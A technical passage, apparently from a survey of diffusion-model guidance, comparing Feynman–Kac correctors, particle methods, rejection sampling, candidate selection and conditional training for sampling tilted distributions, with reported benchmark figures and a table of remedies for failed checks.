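Feynman–Kac correctors address a different error. Skreta, Akhound-Sadegh and colleagues (2025), in *Feynman-Kac Correctors in Diffusion*, start from the fact that a guidance scale γ above 1 doesn't sample the tilted distribution, and derive the weight that makes up the difference. While the guided SDE runs, the logarithm of each particle's weight grows at the rate

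½ γ(γ − 1) β |g|²

where g is the guidance term and β the noise rate. The sampler already computes both scores, so the weight adds almost no work. It resembles the penalty in Jiang and Ma's formula for the ODE, with the opposite sign. At γ = 1 it vanishes.

In the Gaussian example at γ = 3, these weights correct the SDE's N(1.75, 0.194) to exactly N(1.5, 0.25), the tilted distribution. But the weights are quite uneven, and without resampling, 1,000 particles have an ESS of about 85. Weighting 1,000 unguided draws by the third power of the classifier gives an ESS of about 183, so the guided version is the worse choice in such an easy problem. It should do better when unguided draws almost never fall where the tilted distribution is concentrated.

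Skreta and colleagues assume exact scores, so their correctors can't repair a poor classifier. At γ = 1, the weights are exactly 1 even if the guidance term is wrong, so the samples aren't corrected. The twisted sampler is the right choice in this case because it compares every path with the clean classifier.

### What more particles can and cannot fix

*Theoretical Guarantees for SMC-Guided Diffusion Sampling* (Strasman, Cardoso and colleagues, 2026) separates the errors that shrink with more particles from those that don't. The error from using a finite number of particles, N, falls in proportion to 1/√N, so halving it takes four times as many particles. The errors from the starting noise, the learned score, the finite number of steps and inexact weights remain however large N is. Even a perfect particle method would therefore reproduce the hospital model's shortage of smokers. Inexact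 weights aren't a lasting source of error in the twisted sampler, because the inexact estimates cancel, as shown above.

Strasman and colleagues illustrate this on a mixture of four normal distributions. As N grew, the error first fell at the expected rate and then levelled off, because the approximate steps also had errors. They also disturbed one step at a time and found that an early disturbance did less damage than a late one, since more guided steps remained to correct it. If a user can apply finer steps or a better score at only some noise levels, the last ones are the best choice.

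### Newer particle methods

Much of the work in 2026 aims to keep particles from collapsing. Gleich and Schmidler do this by estimating the condition's probability from unguided runs instead of from the average clean point. To save computation, most of these runs take only a few large steps. The method estimates the error of these coarse runs from a smaller number of pairs, each with one coarse and one fine run that use the same random noise. On CIFAR-10, each estimate used five coarse runs and three pairs, and the sampler resampled its 16 particles at only 4 of 100 steps. The corrected estimate can be negative, so the method clips it to between 0 and 1, which adds a small bias.

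The table compares it with TFG, a framework that combines several posterior-mean methods, and with the twisted diffusion sampler. The last column gives the estimated time needed to be 95% sure of at least one success.

| Task | Method | Accuracy | Seconds per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 class | TFG, best setting | 77.1% | 156 |
| | Multilevel particles | 95.6% | 23 |
| ImageNet class | TFG | 20.2% | 230 |
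| | Multilevel particles | 58.3% | 142 |
| Age and gender of a face | TFG | 79.3% | 6.5 |
| | Twisted diffusion sampler | 56.4% | 376 |
| | Multilevel particles with TFG | 93.0% | 88 |

Particles were worth the extra compute where ordinary guidance often failed. On faces, where guidance mostly worked, they improved the results but took a lot of compute to do so. On ImageNet, Gleich and Schmidler also gave both methods the same wall-clock time and let TFG produce several images per attempt. TFG then had at least one success in 67.7% of attempts, compared with 61.3% for particles. Repeated guidance is therefore about as good as particles for someone who needs one good picture.

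These scores count successes and don't measure the distribution. The closest measure is a count of variety on CIFAR-10. On average, 16 finished particles descended from 6.1 starting particles and included 8.5 distinct images of the right class, compared with 2.5 for the best setting of the twisted sampler.

Kalaivanan and colleagues avoid copying particles. Where an ordinary particle method would raise the weights in one region, theirs adds a drift that moves nearby particles towards it. The drift comes from a system of N linear equations built from the similarities between particles, which is quick to solve when N is small. Restoring cat photographs with the right half missing took 122.9 seconds per test image with 16 particles, against 122.1 for the correctors.

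The correctors' 16 restored cat images were nearly identical. The average perceptual distance between two of them was 0.004, compared with 0.23 for the interacting particles. The correctors still had a slightly better average PSNR (15.99 against 15.74 dB), so a user who checked only PSNR would have chosen the collapsed sampler.

Their protein experiment is a cleaner test because part of the answer is known. They measured only distances between parts of a protein, which don't depend on its orientation, so a correct sampler must return randomly oriented structures. Two random orientations differ by 126.5° on average. The correctors' structures differed by 0.6°, while those from the two versions of the interacting method differed by 122.1° and 126.9°. Kalaivanan and colleagues warn that their particles, which never jump, may have difficulty moving between distant groups. Resampling with many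 particles is still more suitable for correcting the shares of samples in well-separated groups.

Tuning the guided step can also limit collapse. In *Specificity-Aware Diffusion Steering via Variance-Reduced Sequential Monte Carlo*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) guide samples towards one distribution and away from another. At selected steps, they try several strengths for part of the guidance and keep the one with the highest ESS. In an exact particle method, this leaves the target unchanged because the weights account for the chosen strength. Their weights are approximate, so the result still needs checking.

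Finished particles from one run are not independent samples. Taking one particle from each of many runs gives independent samples, but they are biased because each run has a small population. In the Gaussian example, picking one of 16 unguided draws with probability proportional to its weight gives a mean of about 0.95 instead of 1.

### Rejection sampling as the sampler

If rejection sampling is fast enough to build the reference sample, it may be fast enough to replace guidance. With a base rate p, it needs 1/p draws on average per accepted sample. A guided draw takes slightly more compute than an unguided one, and some guided samples break the rule.

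Jaiswal and Farooque compared the two on CIFAR-10, with guidance at scale 2.

| Rule | Share of unguided images that pass | Time for rejection relative to guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Enough red pixels | 30.8% | 3.0 times |
| Upper half brighter | 22.5% | 4.2 times |
| Stricter red-pixel rule | 1.7% | 53 to 55 times |

The last figure is uncertain because only about 34 of 2,000 unguided images passed the strict rule. Allowing for that, the factor lies between 38 and 77.

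The comparison counts images that satisfy the rule, not images in the right proportions, which guidance at scale 2 doesn't aim for.

Suppose half of the returning patients generated with guidance are smokers, when the correct share is a quarter. Of 100 such records, at most 67 can go into a correctly balanced set, made up of the 50 non-smokers and 17 of the smokers. This reduces an apparent threefold advantage over rejection to twofold, and the user must already know the correct share to pick those 67. Errors in other columns would reduce the advantage further.

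For a small table model, rejection is practical even at 59 draws per accepted row, and it is better than any of the corrections above. For images, it may be worth making 3 or 4 times as many draws when the proportions matter. Rejection is unrealistic for precise measurements because almost every draw would be rejected.

A compromise is to select candidates during sampling, without a gradient. At each step, the program draws several possible next points and picks one in proportion to its estimated probability of meeting the condition. Jaiswal and Farooque tested this with five candidates on small molecules. Without guidance, 54.3% of the molecules passed a property filter. Selection raised the share to 96.0%, and 97.8% of its molecules were unique. Guidance at scale 10 reached 96.8%, but only 83.2% were unique. Selection took 7.4 times as long as the model's usual sampler. It can't help if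 none of the candidates is moving toward meeting the condition. On a rarer condition for a text-to-image model, it raised the share from 7.2% to only 9.0% and took 16 times as much computation as guidance, which reached 60.0%.

### Training a conditional model

The most demanding remedy is to drop guidance and train a diffusion model that takes the label or measurement as an additional input. Training is otherwise the same as for the unconditional model. The noise prediction then gives the conditional score directly, so there is no need to train a classifier, approximate an average or choose a guidance scale.

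Training a conditional model still leaves errors from the starting noise, the finite steps and the new network. Wu and colleagues note that it also requires a large set of examples paired with conditions, and a new model for each new kind of condition. It isn't automatically more accurate, since their twisted sampler often did better than the best conditionally trained model at designing short protein sections around a fixed fragment.

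Rare conditions are the hardest to learn this way. Jaiswal and Farooque point out that a model trained only on the examples that satisfy a rule has very little data, which in their text-to-image experiment would have been 6.1% of 30,000 pictures. Training one model on all the data, with the condition as an input, helps it learn the rare cases from the common ones. When the condition is a measurement, a simulator can often generate as many training pairs as needed.

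*Internal Guidance as a Sampling Method for Tilted Diffusion Models* (McDonald and Bartlett, 2026) presents a method that needs special training only once for a whole family of targets. If the data are tilted by a factor exp(v · x₀), the average clean point behind a noisy x equals the unconditional model's average at the shifted point x + v(1 − a²)/a. So the sampler can shift the model's input instead of changing its output. To handle a yes-or-no condition, McDonald and Bartlett write the data as strings of 1 and −1 and add an entry that records whether the condition holds. Tilting that entry raises the odds of the condition without changing the proportions among the strings that meet it.

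An ordinary diffusion model is unreliable at the shifted points because it wasn't trained on such inputs. The method therefore requires training a model on data stretched along the extra entry, so it can't be added to an existing model. So far, the tests have covered only small problems, such as Sudoku grids and handwritten digits.

### Matching the remedy to the failed check

| Failed check | Remedy to try first | What would make it fail |
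|---|---|---|
| Mean or spread is wrong within a single group | Langevin steps at zero noise | An inaccurate score near zero noise |
| Groups, or branches of an "or" rule, have the wrong shares | Rejection sampling if the condition is common enough, otherwise a particle method | Too few particles |
| A scale above 1 misses the tilted distribution | Feynman–Kac weights, or Langevin steps if there is one group | Inexact scores |
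| Samples of one condition are nearly identical | Scale 1, then a better guidance term | Particle collapse, which produces the same symptom |
| Guided samples match the rejection sample but not the real data | A better unconditional model, or a conditional one | Too little data for the condition |
| Coverage is wrong over thousands of measurements | A conditional model trained on simulated pairs | A simulator that differs from reality |

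If the model is fast enough, Geyfman and colleagues' estimators, which average over candidates drawn from it, belong in the second row with the particle methods.

After any of these changes, the user has to repeat all the checks, including those that passed before. Langevin steps can fix the spread of one column but distort another, and a particle method can correct the shares on average while each run returns nearly identical samples. The final check should use a fresh reference sample, because if the user tries ten settings against the same reference and keeps the closest, its match is partly due to chance.

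Particle methods also raise the noise floor. If 5,000 samples come from groups of 16 particles with about 6 surviving ancestors each, they are equivalent to at most about 1,900 independent samples. With a 20-bin histogram and a reference set of 5,000 samples, the floor rises from 0.035 to nearly 0.05.

McDonald and Bartlett show how a method that is correct in theory can fail once a network replaces the exact formula. There are 288 valid 4 × 4 Sudoku grids, and a correct sampler should produce them equally often. They drew 3,000 valid grids each with the exact average and the trained network. The exact version produced each grid between 4 and 21 times and passed a chi-squared test for equal frequencies (p = 0.60). The network produced 287 of the 288 grids, so a check for missing grids would have found almost nothing wrong, but it failed the chi-squared test (p < 0.0001). Judging by the size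 of the test statistic, the network's probability for a typical grid was off by about a fifth.
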